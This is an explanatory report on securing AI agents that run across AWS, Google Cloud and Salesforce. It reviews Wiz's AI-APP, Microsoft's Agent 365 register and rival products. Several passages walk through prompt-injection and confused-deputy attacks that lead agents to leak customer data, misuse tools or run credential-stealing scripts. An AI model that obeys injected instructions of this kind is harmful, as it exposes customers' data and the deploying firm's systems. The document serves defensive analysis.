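# Securing AI applications and agents across several cloud platforms

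## The parts of an AI application and who runs them

An AI application is software built around an AI model, usually a large language model, together with the data, tools, accounts and infrastructure it needs. Many now contain agents, which are programs in which a model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and carries them out through tools. A chatbot that only writes text for someone to read is not an agent in this sense. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that companies mostly used AI to retrieve knowledge in 2025 and had moved on by 2026 to agents that call other systems and change production settings.

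Most companies don't run every part of an AI application themselves. They rent the model from one supplier and the computing environment from another, and keep the data in business software from a third. Each supplier secures its own part and keeps its own records, so each supplier's records may show only part of an attack that passes through all of them.

### One request through three companies

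A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that answers questions about orders and issues refunds. The agent uses a model on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS sells access to models from several makers. The agent itself runs on Google Cloud, and the customer records are in Salesforce, a business application that a third company operates. Google Cloud uses a similar example, a support portal that handles warranty claims, to explain its security controls for agents.

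A customer types that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The retailer owns the chat page and can read the message, require a login or reject the request. The message then goes to the agent runtime, a cloud provider's managed service for running agents. Google operates this runtime, but the retailer wrote the agent's code and can take the agent offline. Inside the runtime, an agent framework (a code library for building agents) assembles the text for the model from the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools.

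That text travels to a model endpoint, the network address at which AWS answers requests to the model. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, logging is off by default. If the retailer turns it on, the log holds the full request, the full reply and the caller's identity. The log must stay in the same AWS account and region as the calls, and it leaves out calls through some of Bedrock's endpoints. Even with logging on, the retailer has to combine the record of what the model read, which is at AWS, with the record of what the agent did, which is at Google.

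Whether AWS itself can see the traffic depends on the model. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that neither AWS nor the model makers access customers' prompts and responses. According to AWS's newer *Data retention* page, however, a customer who wants Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must allow AWS to keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days and have people review them, because the model's maker requires human review as a condition of access. The maker does not receive the content because, according to AWS's *Data protection* page, model makers cannot enter the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models. If the retailer's AWS account forbids retention, Bedrock rejects every request to the Fable models, which can stop an agent running at Google. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, whatever the customer's setting.

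The retailer can also place a content filter at the endpoint to check text going into or out of the model. Vendors usually call this filter a guardrail.

The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run a function, in this case one that fetches the customer's order. According to AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response*, the model never runs the tool itself. In most uses, the AWS customer's own code runs it. In a "server-side" mode, Bedrock runs it through a function or gateway that the AWS customer has registered. The retailer uses the ordinary mode, so the framework inside Google's runtime receives the request and passes it to the tool. The point between the request and its execution is a good place for a security rule, because the model's choice is known and whoever runs the tool can still refuse.

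Some companies put a gateway at this point to apply rules to the agent traffic that passes through it. It has no effect on traffic that takes another route. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a gateway for traffic from Google Cloud's agent runtime, with a version for clusters of machines outside Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* explains that Google's content filter, Model Armor, can work both at the gateway and in the runtime. AWS's gateway can inspect the individual parameters of a tool call, which a retailer would need in order to allow a $20 refund but stop a $2,000 one.

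The tool call now leaves Google for Salesforce. It may travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It arrives under a service identity, the account the agent acts under, and has that account's permissions. Salesforce operates the application and the retailer decides what the account may read or change, so either can refuse the request. But Salesforce receives only an ordinary request from a valid account, without the conversation that led to it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries warn more generally that tools may act outside the monitoring boundary of the agent's own system, which makes their actions hard to account for.

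The order record then goes back to the framework, which sends it to AWS in a new request to the model. The model produces either another tool call, for the refund, or a reply to the customer. Data crosses from one company to another six times to look up the order and answer the customer, and a refund through Salesforce adds four more crossings.

Any check along this route can fail. When a check doesn't respond, a system that fails open lets the action through, so during an outage the retailer would issue unchecked refunds. A system that fails closed stops the action, so customers would have to wait. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) takes the stricter position that an action should go ahead only if every applicable control confirms it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want agents to stop and hand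 uncertain cases to a person. Neither source estimates what these interruptions would cost.

### Prompt injection

In this exchange, the model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's complaint and the order record all as text. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the chat or leave it somewhere the agent will read later, such as an order note, an email or a web page. The second method, called indirect prompt injection, is harder for the retailer to handle because the person chatting with the agent may be innocent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

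AWS argues that instructing the model to ignore such text is unreliable, because a language model works with probabilities and an injected instruction can override the developer's. It recommends fixed rules outside the model that determine which tools the agent can use, which operations it can perform and which data it can reach. AWS sells products that enforce such rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds regardless. If the agent's Salesforce account cannot export the customer list, no wording in an order note will make it do so. For the same reason, Tallam aims to block an injection's intended effects instead of trying to recognise the injected text.

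This approach is limited because fixed rules cannot remove abilities the agent needs for its job. The retailer's agent must be able to read orders and grant refunds, so an attacker can still inject instructions to do either.

### How customer and provider divide the work

Cloud providers call the split between their duties and the customer's "shared responsibility". Microsoft divides an AI application into a platform layer (the model and what it runs on), an application layer (the software that calls the model) and a usage layer (the people and policies around it). Security duties generally fall to whoever performs the task. The provider decides which controls, if any, to offer the customer as settings, and this decision matters more as the provider's share of the duties grows.

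The retailer's application combines a model endpoint and a managed runtime. Its office staff probably also use an enterprise copilot, an AI assistant built into office or business software and run by the software's vendor. The customer has quite different jobs under each of these three arrangements.

| | Model endpoint | Managed agent runtime | Enterprise copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud's Agent Runtime | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
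| Provider runs | The model and its infrastructure | The environment in which the agent's code executes | The whole application, including the model and its safety systems |
| Customer decides | Prompts, tools, filters, permissions and all agent code | Agent code, tools and permissions | Users, data access and the settings the vendor offers |
| Customer can see | Every prompt, reply and tool call that passes through its own code | What its agent code records, plus the provider's telemetry | What the vendor's logs and administration pages show |

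The customer sees less from left to right because its own code handles less of the traffic. With a bare endpoint, the retailer's software writes each prompt and receives each tool call, so it can keep a full record even if AWS's logging is off. On a managed runtime, the retailer still writes the agent but needs the provider's telemetry to know what happened outside the agent's code. In a copilot, the vendor assembles the prompt, picks the tools and runs them. The customer has no code in the path, so it depends on the vendor's audit log, a record of who did what and when, which can have gaps. The customer is in a similar position with a third-party agent platform, a service that runs its agents outside its own cloud accounts. The customer may design the agent, but the platform's owner determines how much of the agent's activity is visible.

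Microsoft recommends that companies start with copilots because they take the least expertise to secure. In a separate assurance document, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the copilot's full application stack, including plugin governance, whereas on Azure AI it shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration. The recommendation is sensible for a firm without security staff, but it also favours a product Microsoft sells. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, lists limited visibility into the model's behaviour and dependence on the provider's safety systems among the risks of such fully managed software.

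CoSAI also works through a case similar to the retailer's, in which a prompt injection gets past the filters of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model's maker accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud provider accountable for the isolation that contains the damage. The application's developer is accountable for filters, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could reach, and responding to the incident. The retailer both built and deployed its agent, so it has half of these duties, including the ones most likely to have prevented the leak.

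CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its table of cloud arrangements marks most layers of a managed platform as "shared". The table also makes the agent platform's provider responsible for tool-calling prompts on such platforms, although in AWS's ordinary mode the customer's code runs the tool. A retailer that read only this table might think someone else was responsible for tool calls.

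The cloud companies' own statements are more general. AWS applies its standard division of responsibility to Bedrock, under which it protects the infrastructure and customers look after their content and configuration. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no responsibility model specific to AI. Google Cloud promises to secure the infrastructure and the platform and to give customers tools to protect their data, code and models. These statements leave unclear who must notice when a request that was fine at AWS turns harmful at Salesforce. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, addresses a related concern in its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). It had already spread 247 control objectives across five roles in the AI supply chain, but had designed that scheme for AI services in general. It wrote a separate model for agents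 because they act on their own, delegate to other agents, keep memories and use tools across organisations.

### Attacks made of permitted steps

Security tools for servers and storage look for things that are wrong in themselves, such as a database open to the internet, a missing patch, an account with too many rights, or a file leaving the network. Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, argues that such controls fit agents badly because they evaluate one request at a time. The controls can check whether an account may read a record, but not what the account read ten minutes ago or on whose behalf it is acting.

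An injected instruction could lead the retailer's agent to look up one customer's address and include it in a reply to another. The agent is allowed to read addresses and to reply to customers, so AWS logs a normal model call, Salesforce logs a normal lookup, and the chat page shows a normal answer. The breach lies in the combination of these steps, and spotting it requires comparing at least two of the records. Wiz sells an AI application protection platform (AI-APP), a product meant to list, assess and monitor every layer of an AI application. It describes a similar chatbot attack in which each step, taken alone, "can appear expected".

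The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate to investigators because every action came from the trusted agent's account. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with less authority gets a more privileged program to misuse its authority.

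These examples are hypothetical, so they do not show how often such attacks succeed. Wiz's attacker gets in through a flaw in the login, and the purchasing agent had far more access than it needed. Conventional tools can find both faults, and fixing either would have stopped the attack that relied on it. This is why AWS insists that traditional security controls still apply in full to agents. But those tools cannot judge whether a sequence of steps is harmful when each step is acceptable on its own, and in the retailer's case three companies hold the evidence needed to make that judgement.

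A company in this position has three questions to answer before it can call its application secure:

1. What must a protection product cover, if an attack can run through the model, the agent, its tools, its accounts and its data?
2. Can one rule, such as a limit on refunds, hold in every cloud when each provider has its own gateways, filters and permissions?
3. Who can monitor and stop an agent that runs on another company's platform, where the customer sees only what the owner chooses to show?

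## Wiz's protection platform and what it tries to cover

Wiz introduced the name "AI application protection platform" (AI-APP) on 23 March 2026 at RSAC, a security conference in San Francisco. Google had just bought the company, and Clauday's *Wiz Launches AI-APP* describes the product as Google Cloud's first new platform since the purchase. Wiz calls it the "natural evolution" of the cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP), a type of product Wiz already sold.

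A CNAPP checks the cloud accounts in which a company builds and runs its software. It combines several security tools. In Wiz's version, according to the aggregator site AI Era, one tool looks for unsafe settings, such as a database open to the internet, and another protects the machines and containers that run the software. Others check what each account may do, find where sensitive data is stored, and scan code before release.

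The tools are more useful together. Suppose two of the retailer's servers have the same unpatched flaw. One faces the internet and runs under an account that can read the customer database, while the other sits on an internal network and can't reach anything valuable. A simple scanner reports two identical flaws. A CNAPP ranks the exposed server first because it also checks each server's network exposure and account permissions.

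A CNAPP built for ordinary software would find the server, the account and the database, but it would not detect that a program on the server uses a model to make decisions, or that the model can request refunds. Wiz says AI-APP adds this information in three stages: it lists a company's AI applications, works out how an attacker could exploit them, and monitors them while they run.

### Building the inventory

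A quarter of respondents to Wiz's own 2025 survey could not see which AI services were running in their environment, according to the trade site Techzine. Wiz also found that 18% of organisations rely only on AI components that came with something else they use. According to Wiz's *Seeing AI Clearly*, no single method finds all the AI a company uses, so the platform combines several.

The most direct method is for Wiz to connect to the customer's accounts through the cloud providers' own interfaces and read which models, agents and related services they contain. Wiz calls this "agentless" discovery because it needs no "agent" in the older sense of a monitoring program installed on each machine. For the retailer, this method should find the model on Bedrock and the agent on Google's runtime.

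For AI inside business software, Wiz relies on connections to the vendors. At launch it named OpenAI and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In April 2026 Wiz announced wider coverage of Copilot Studio and of three similar platforms: AWS's AgentCore, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and Salesforce's Agentforce. These connections can show only what each vendor's interface makes available.

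Agents that a company builds for itself may not appear in any provider's list. Wiz scans source code for agent frameworks, models and tools, and examines the machines the software runs on. Its Workload Explainer then uses AI to describe how the parts of a custom-built application fit together. These descriptions can be wrong, and Wiz's posts about the feature don't give an error rate.

Wiz also reads the logs of calls to models. Agents differ in language and design, but they all have to call a model, so Wiz treats these calls as a "natural choke point". For this to work, the retailer must have turned on Bedrock's logging. Network traffic can also reveal shadow AI (AI services that staff adopted without approval) and connections to outside MCP servers.

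The results go into an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), a list of the parts of each AI system. Wiz's *AI Inventory* lists model versions, endpoints and the underlying cloud services as typical entries. If someone discovers a flaw in a model or library, a company can look up which of its applications use it. The AI-BOM needs constant updating because an agent can attach new tools without being redeployed.

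Wiz concedes that shadow AI outside the cloud, such as browser tools and local experiments, needs separate governance. In August 2026, it began to close part of this gap by announcing a sensor that lists the AI tools on developers' computers (Wiz, 2026). The sensor was only in private preview, a trial for selected customers. Microsoft approaches the same problem with a register of agents across several clouds.

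### The attack-path graph

To find out which applications are dangerous, Wiz needs more than an inventory, so it arranges their parts in a graph, a network of points joined by links. The points include endpoints, accounts, models, tools and databases. A link records a relationship between two points, for example that an agent runs under a certain account, or that the account can read a certain database. An attack path is a chain of links from something an outsider can reach to something worth stealing.

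Wiz demonstrates this with a customer-service chatbot. Wiz's *Understanding and Reducing AI Risk in Modern Applications* gives four findings about it, one from each layer of the application:

1. The agent has a public endpoint, and a flaw lets visitors get around the login.
2. The model runs on a cloud provider's platform with misconfigured content filters.
3. The model and the agent can reach internal datasets that contain sensitive information.
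4. The agent has tools that can read this information and reveal it.

Each finding could be harmless in another setting. A login bypass matters little if the chatbot only provides opening hours, and a weak filter exposes no secrets if the model has no access to any. Many internal programs can read customer data, and customer-service agents are useful because they have tools that fetch records.

In this chatbot, though, the findings form a single attack route. An outsider gets past the login and injects an instruction that the filter misses. The agent then calls its tool, which reads the data with the agent's permissions, and the chatbot returns the data in its reply. An ordinary scanner might rank each finding low, but a graph that contains all four can show the whole route.

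The graph also helps teams decide what to fix. Repairing the login would leave the path open to anyone with a genuine customer account, and even a well-configured filter misses some injections. Limits outside the model, such as narrower permissions or fewer tools, are more reliable. Most security teams would treat a broken login on a public site as urgent whatever lay behind it, so Wiz understates the risk by calling all four findings benign on their own.

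Wiz has published two versions of the finding about data. In the launch post, the developers had trained the model on sensitive data, whereas in the post on risk, the model and agent can access it. The retailer can quickly withdraw access to a database, but a model trained on customer records might repeat them without calling any tool, so the retailer would have to retrain or replace it. Only the version about access fits an attack in which the agent fetches the data through a tool.

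Wiz adds two kinds of information to its graph that an ordinary CNAPP would lack. It classifies each tool by what it can do, such as read data, change a system or execute code, and it sends test inputs to public AI endpoints. The tests can show whether a model would obey an injected instruction, while the graph can only show what would follow if it did.

The retailer's path runs through AWS, Google Cloud and Salesforce, so Wiz would need connections to all three. If one were missing, the path Wiz shows would stop where that company's systems begin, and the application would look safer than it is.

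### Detecting attacks as they happen

The graph describes attacks that could happen, but 40% of organisations also struggle to reconstruct what their agents have already done, according to a Palo Alto Networks report covered in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026). Wiz tries to address this by collecting signals at the model, on the workload (the machine or container where the agent runs) and in the cloud account.

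Wiz's *AI Runtime Threat Detection* follows one attack through the model, the workload and the cloud account. An attacker prompts a publicly exposed agent to download and run a script. At the model, Wiz flags the input as suspicious. On the workload, it observes the agent running the script, which looks for credentials and tries to give the attacker remote control. In the cloud account, it records unusual identity activity and the export of a database to outside storage. Wiz links these signals and presents them as a single threat.

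Wiz labels the machines, accounts and processes that belong to AI systems to help analysts interpret the signals. An analyst can then see from an alert that an AI agent tried to get credentials, while an ordinary tool would show only that some process did.

Wiz uses the attack to argue that content filters are not enough. The prompt may look ordinary, and the model has no way to check what the script will do. A filter strict enough to stop the attack would also stop legitimate downloads. The argument is sound, but the example favours the product, because searching for credentials is unusual behaviour for almost any program and conventional monitoring of the machine might well catch it.

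An instruction that makes the retailer's agent send one customer's address to another customer is harder to detect, because it starts no strange process and contacts no malicious website. Wiz would have to recognise the attack from the prompt or the pattern of tool calls. Wiz says it can detect rogue agents and suspicious database writes, but it doesn't work through an example in which the agent performs only its normal actions.

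According to Wiz's *What is AI-APP?*, the platform monitors behaviour "out-of-band", from outside the path that requests take, so stopping an attack takes a further step. For example, the monitor cannot hold back a $2,000 refund while it checks the amount. But an outage at the monitor doesn't interrupt the agent, so the retailer doesn't have to choose between failing open and failing closed.

Google Cloud's *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz*, however, advertises that Wiz can block exploitation attempts. Wiz does this with a sensor on the customer's machines that uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs in the operating system's core. The two descriptions are probably compatible. Such a sensor can stop a malicious script from running, but the machine sends a refund to Salesforce as an ordinary request, with nothing to mark it as an attack.

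### Coverage by type of AI system

The table lists the functions that Wiz and Google Cloud describe for four parts of a company's AI. "Claimed" means they mention a function without explaining how it works for that part, and "via" means the function depends on another company's interface or product.

| | Discover | Assess | Detect | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoints | Yes, via the cloud provider's interface and call logs | Yes: public exposure, missing or misconfigured filters | Claimed: suspicious prompts and replies | Only via a separate filter, such as the provider's or Cloudflare's |
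| Agent frameworks | Yes, in source code and on running machines | Yes: unsafe use of tools, credentials left in code | Indirectly, on the machine that runs the framework | Unsafe code before it enters the repository; no block on tool calls described |
| Enterprise copilots | Agents in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, via the vendor's interface | Claimed: access to sensitive data, via the vendor's interface | Claimed, via the vendor's logs | None described; depends on the vendor |
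| Self-hosted agents | Yes, partly through AI-written descriptions | Yes: tools, permissions, reachable data | Yes, with a sensor on the machine | Exploitation attempts, with the sensor; no block on permitted tool calls described |

Coverage is strongest where the customer controls the machine and weakest for copilots. The release status of the copilot features is also uncertain. *Wiz Release Radar* (pisinger, 2026), a tracker that a language model compiles from Wiz's announcements, listed visibility into Copilot Studio as generally available in April. A month later, it listed a feature in private preview that finds Copilot Studio agents with no login or with overly powerful tools. Perhaps Wiz could list the agents before it could assess their risks.

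An outside monitor can block or otherwise intervene in Copilot Studio only as far as Microsoft allows. Microsoft has introduced its own real-time protection for agents as they run, which is in preview.

Hackread's *Understanding Wiz’s Approach to Securing the AI Supply Chain* lists model governance, fairness reviews, regulatory compliance and model poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data) as things Wiz doesn't cover. However, Wiz gives model poisoning as an example of the risks in its models layer, so a buyer concerned about poisoning has reason to ask what the product checks.

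### Additions in November 2026

Google tied Wiz more closely to its own cloud in November. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google's continuous monitoring of workloads feeds into Wiz's graph. Google says its threat intelligence can start automated hunts, which reconstruct the chain of programs that ran on a machine and isolate the threat.

In the same set of updates, Google released a preview feature that lets agents identify themselves to services on AWS and Azure, and to MCP servers, without long-lived keys. This would help a company like the retailer, because a thief with a long-lived key can act as the agent until someone cancels the key. The feature establishes which agent is calling, but each service still has to control what the agent may do.

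Later that month, Wiz launched an AI agent to find hidden AI risks inside companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026). The agent extends the inventory, which the rest of the platform depends on.

### Rival products and the lack of test results

Palo Alto Networks sells functions comparable to Wiz's through two products, Prisma AIRS for AI and Cortex Cloud for cloud accounts. Its release notes list the kinds of limits that Wiz's marketing posts tend to leave out. In November 2025, its products could discover agents only on AWS's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI services, and could observe their behavior mainly on AWS (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). They would then have missed the retailer's agent, which runs on Google's cloud.

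By August 2026 Palo Alto Networks (2026) had combined the findings of both products, so customers no longer had to switch between them to see everything. This was available only to customers who managed the service from its Americas region. The company also began scanning "skills", packages that give an agent new abilities and can contain executable scripts. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Detection & Response in Cortex Cloud* covers threats such as prompt injection and model tampering, which makes it similar to Wiz's runtime function.

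Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, announced a more ambitious product, Agent Security, on 2 December 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Akamai launches agent security for enterprise AI tools* that it finds agents on platforms from AWS, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce, as well as agents built elsewhere. It shows which agents have more access than they need, identifies successful attacks and lets customers block them. Akamai says that customers need not install software or change their agents, but it is unclear how the product can block an attack under those conditions. Customers cannot buy it until the first quarter of 2027.

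No independent test supports the entries in the coverage table or these rivals' claims. Agent Security Index's *AI Agent Runtime Security Platforms in 2026* (2026) compares 23 products, but it takes every fact from the sellers' own sites and doesn't rank the products by test score. Wiz cites other evidence, including customer reviews and an award from the analyst firm Latio.

Wiz also reports that Atlas, its research system for finding software flaws, had a 90.9% success rate on CyberGym, a public benchmark. Atlas was not yet on sale, and its score doesn't measure how many attacks on agents AI-APP catches or how many false alarms AI-APP raises. A company could run its own trial of AI-APP, for example by setting up test agents in each cloud and counting how many it finds.

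### New category or new name

Wiz calls AI-APP "an entirely new class of security tooling". It argues that agents behave differently from one run to the next and can query databases or execute code, so neither infrastructure scans nor code scans show what they will do. In Techzine's *Wiz sees big impact of AI on runtime security*, Cohen of Wiz cites the s1ngularity malware, which abused AI tools on developers' laptops. The usual methods of analysing malware work less well when an attacker writes malicious instructions in plain language.

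Wiz's history weakens the case for AI-APP as a new category. Wiz had already announced an AI bill of materials, checks for misconfigured AI services and attack-path analysis for AI, all within its CNAPP. Wiz (2025) described the launches at its 2025 conference, including some concerning AI agents, as extensions of the same graph. In November 2026, the Agent Security Index still listed the product as "Wiz AI-SPM" (AI security posture management), the name Wiz used before AI-APP.

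Amiram Shachar, chief executive of the rival firm Upwind, argues that AI security has to be part of every existing layer of cloud security rather than a separate category, according to The Next Web's *Upwind, the next-gen wiz, now secures every corner of the AI stack*. This view suits Upwind, which sells cloud security. But Wiz partly agrees, since its guide warns buyers against treating AI security as a standalone problem. Cohen, too, says some of what Wiz has seen was "just the same old identity things, network things".

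The chatbot example supports the view that AI-APP is an enlarged CNAPP, so "natural evolution" describes it better than "entirely new class". A CNAPP already looks for the exposed endpoint, the broken login and the access to data. The classification of tools, the checks on content filters and the monitoring of prompts are specific to AI. A company that already has a CNAPP should ask which of these AI functions it lacks.

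The name "AI-APP" also affects what people buy. Wiz's guide tells buyers to demand agentless discovery and a unified security graph, which are also the main features of Wiz's product. The guide does not list blocking a harmful tool call before it runs. By these criteria, a monitor that noticed the $2,000 refund afterwards would count as an AI-APP, but a gateway that could stop the refund would not.

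### Google's ownership

Google paid $32 billion for Wiz. The all-cash purchase closed in March 2026 after US antitrust clearance, according to the blog AI Shield Daily (2026). Customers worry about whether a Google company will protect their applications on AWS and Azure as well as it protects those on Google Cloud.

Google says Wiz will continue to cover other cloud platforms. In ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes*, Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, says "It is a multi-cloud world" and that every company will need to remain multi-cloud. Google has a commercial reason to keep that coverage, since a monitor that neglected AWS and Azure would lose much of its value to the companies that use them. An undated AWS Marketplace page, *WIZ Cloud Infrastructure Security Platform*, offers Wiz for sale.

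The product's development since the purchase also gives some support to Google's promise. The April additions covered agent platforms from AWS, Microsoft and Salesforce as well as Google's. According to pisinger, runtime detection for Google's Cloud Run became generally available in May 2026, when Wiz already covered the equivalent services at AWS and Microsoft. This order suggests that Google was not favouring its own cloud.

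There are still reasons for doubt. Wiz has to map the weak points, permissions and sensitive data in its customers' cloud accounts, so a competitor's subsidiary now holds this information for accounts at AWS and Azure. Google is also integrating Wiz into its own products. *Google Cloud sets out AI security plan with Gemini & Wiz* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google outlined a plan to combine Wiz with its Gemini models, its code-repair tool CodeMender and Mandiant in a single platform. The November additions continue in that direction. Even if Google keeps every promise about AWS and Azure, it could still give its own cloud the deepest integration.

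Much of Wiz's coverage depends on interfaces that AWS and Microsoft control, and both now have less reason to improve those interfaces for a company that Google owns. Customers can check for uneven treatment by comparing when each feature arrives on each cloud. They cannot see who at Google has access to Wiz's map of their AWS and Azure accounts, so they would need to settle that in the contract.

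## Microsoft's register of agents across several clouds

Wiz finds agents by scanning cloud accounts, source code and machines. Microsoft's Agent 365 is built around a central register, which an administrator connects to each platform where a company's agents run. The register lists each agent with details such as its owner and the tools it uses.

Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026. Microsoft charges $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, and also includes the product in its Microsoft 365 E7 subscription. Microsoft began retiring an older agent registry on the same day so that customers would have a single list, according to its *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026). By mid-November, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents, Microsoft (2026) reports. The figure doesn't show how many run on other companies' platforms. Agents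 built with Microsoft's own tools join the register automatically, so they may account for most of the total.

Microsoft's register imports agents from other platforms through a feature that Microsoft launched as "registry sync" and now calls "connected platforms". The feature first covered Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which Google had already renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. By June it also covered Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, an agent service for querying company data. In April, Microsoft (2026) planned to make the feature generally available in July, but it was still in preview in mid-November. Microsoft warns in its manual that preview features "aren't meant for production use".

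### Setting up a connection

Suppose the retailer has a second agent, which reorders stock and runs on Bedrock's original agent service. To add it to the register, an administrator creates an AWS user account for Microsoft's software, gives the account permissions and generates an access key. In Microsoft's administration site, the administrator then names the connection, chooses Bedrock and a region, and enters the key. Microsoft checks that the key works and saves the connection.

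As of June 2026, Microsoft's manual listed ten permissions for the AWS account. Six only allow the account to read information about agents and their versions. Three allow it to call models, run existing agents and run "inline" agents, which the caller defines in the request. The last allows it to delete agents.

The delete permission has an obvious use, because administrators can delete agents from the register. The manual doesn't explain why Microsoft also needs permission to run them, which isn't required for listing them. Okta's *Configure AWS IAM Identity Center for AI agent imports* describes a similar import into the company's own product. For Bedrock agents, Okta asks for two permissions to read the agents and one to confirm which account is calling.

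The other three platforms also require powerful credentials:

| Platform | What the administrator supplies | What the credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Access key and secret | Listing, running and deleting agents; calling models |
| Google Vertex AI | Key to a service account | Listing and deleting agents, or much more if the administrator picks the ready-made Administrator role |
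| Salesforce Agentforce | Consumer key and secret | Using Salesforce's programming interfaces as a chosen user, including to manage data |
| Databricks Genie | Client ID and secret | Administering the workspace |

The Salesforce credential matters most to the retailer, whose customer records are in Salesforce. The administrator chooses which Salesforce user the connection runs as, and that user's permissions determine what the credential can reach. If that user can read every customer record, a thief with the credential could probably read them too. A user created only for this connection, with only the access it needs, would be safer.

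Once the connection is in place, the administrator presses a button to import the agents. The June manual said scheduled imports would come in a later release. Until then, an agent created after an import would stay off the list until someone pressed the button again. Microsoft's November announcement says the register syncs agents once a platform is connected, but not how often.

The import includes a description of each agent, the platform it came from, its owner and its tools. For agents on some platforms, the register now also shows what people asked the agent to do, which models, tools and other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. This could help the retailer's investigators, who would otherwise have to get the same information from each platform. Microsoft doesn't say in the announcement which platforms supply it.

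### What an administrator can do from the register

According to Cloud Wars, deletion was the first action Microsoft offered for imported agents, and it works only if the other platform supports it. In May, Microsoft said that starting and stopping agents would follow "soon". These actions affect a whole agent, which is useful when it has no owner or is clearly out of control. But deleting the customer-service agent because of one bad refund would also stop it from answering customers' questions.

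The register can't stop the bad refund, because the retailer's agent sends the request from Google's runtime to Salesforce and the request never passes through Microsoft. At best, the register shows the refund afterwards. To block it, the retailer still needs a rule at a gateway or in the runtime.

Microsoft's Agent 365 offers tighter control over some agents through network controls that can restrict which websites they connect to, filter file transfers and help block malicious prompts. At launch, these controls covered agents made in Copilot Studio and agents on employees' devices, so they wouldn't have applied to the retailer's agent at Google.

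### Entra Agent ID

Microsoft also gives imported agents an identity in Entra, its service for managing accounts and logins. This identity, called an Entra Agent ID, represents an agent instead of a person. Imported Bedrock agents already had one by November, when Microsoft announced that agents from other connected platforms would receive one automatically. The rollout covers AgentCore (AWS's newer platform for running agents), Vertex AI, Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI and several others, and Microsoft expects to complete it in December.

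A common identity makes agents easier to track. The stock agent might have one name in AWS and another in a spreadsheet of approved software, but security staff can record its owner, risk rating and end date in a single Entra entry. Microsoft says customers can also apply access policies to the agent and revoke its access.

The effect of revocation depends on how the agent logs in. In Microsoft's guide to agents on other platforms, a Bedrock agent that needs data from Microsoft 365 asks a helper program running alongside it, called a sidecar, for a token. The sidecar gets the token from Entra, and the agent presents it to the Microsoft service, which checks it before granting access. If Entra stops issuing tokens, the agent loses access to that service.

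A developer has to build this arrangement. In Microsoft's instructions for Bedrock, the sidecar runs in a separate container, and the agent must request its credentials from the sidecar. Automatic registration doesn't change the agent's code, so an agent can have an Entra identity that it never uses to log in. The retailer's refund agent reaches Salesforce through a Salesforce account, so revoking its Entra identity would probably not stop it from issuing refunds. The retailer would have to disable the Salesforce account or stop the agent at Google.

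### Agents that the register misses

The June version of registry sync had a large gap in its coverage of AWS. All ten permissions in the manual belong to Bedrock, and those that concern agents cover its original agent service. Okta's instructions show that AgentCore has separate permissions, none of which were on Microsoft's list. A company that had moved its agents to AgentCore could have successfully connected AWS to the register without seeing any of those agents. Microsoft's November announcement lists AgentCore among the connected platforms, which should close the gap for customers with the new version.

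The connections leave other gaps. Each AWS connection uses an access key for one account and a region that the administrator specifies, so agents in other accounts or regions need further connections. The import reads lists that agent platforms keep, so it misses an agent that a developer builds with an open-source framework and runs on an ordinary rented server. The server appears in AWS's records, but the agent isn't in any list of agents. Wiz's scans of code and machines are better suited to finding it.

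The retailer's customer-service agent runs at Google but uses a model on Bedrock. Connecting Microsoft's register to Google should find this agent, but connecting it to AWS would find only the stock agent, because a model endpoint isn't an agent. The AWS connection therefore wouldn't show that customers' messages pass through AWS.

For agents on employees' computers, Microsoft uses its device-management and security products, Intune and Defender, instead of platform connections. At launch, customers in an early-access programme could find OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install themselves, on Windows devices and block common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to cover the coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code as well, and to show which MCP servers each local agent used and which cloud resources it could reach.

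### The risk of keeping the keys together

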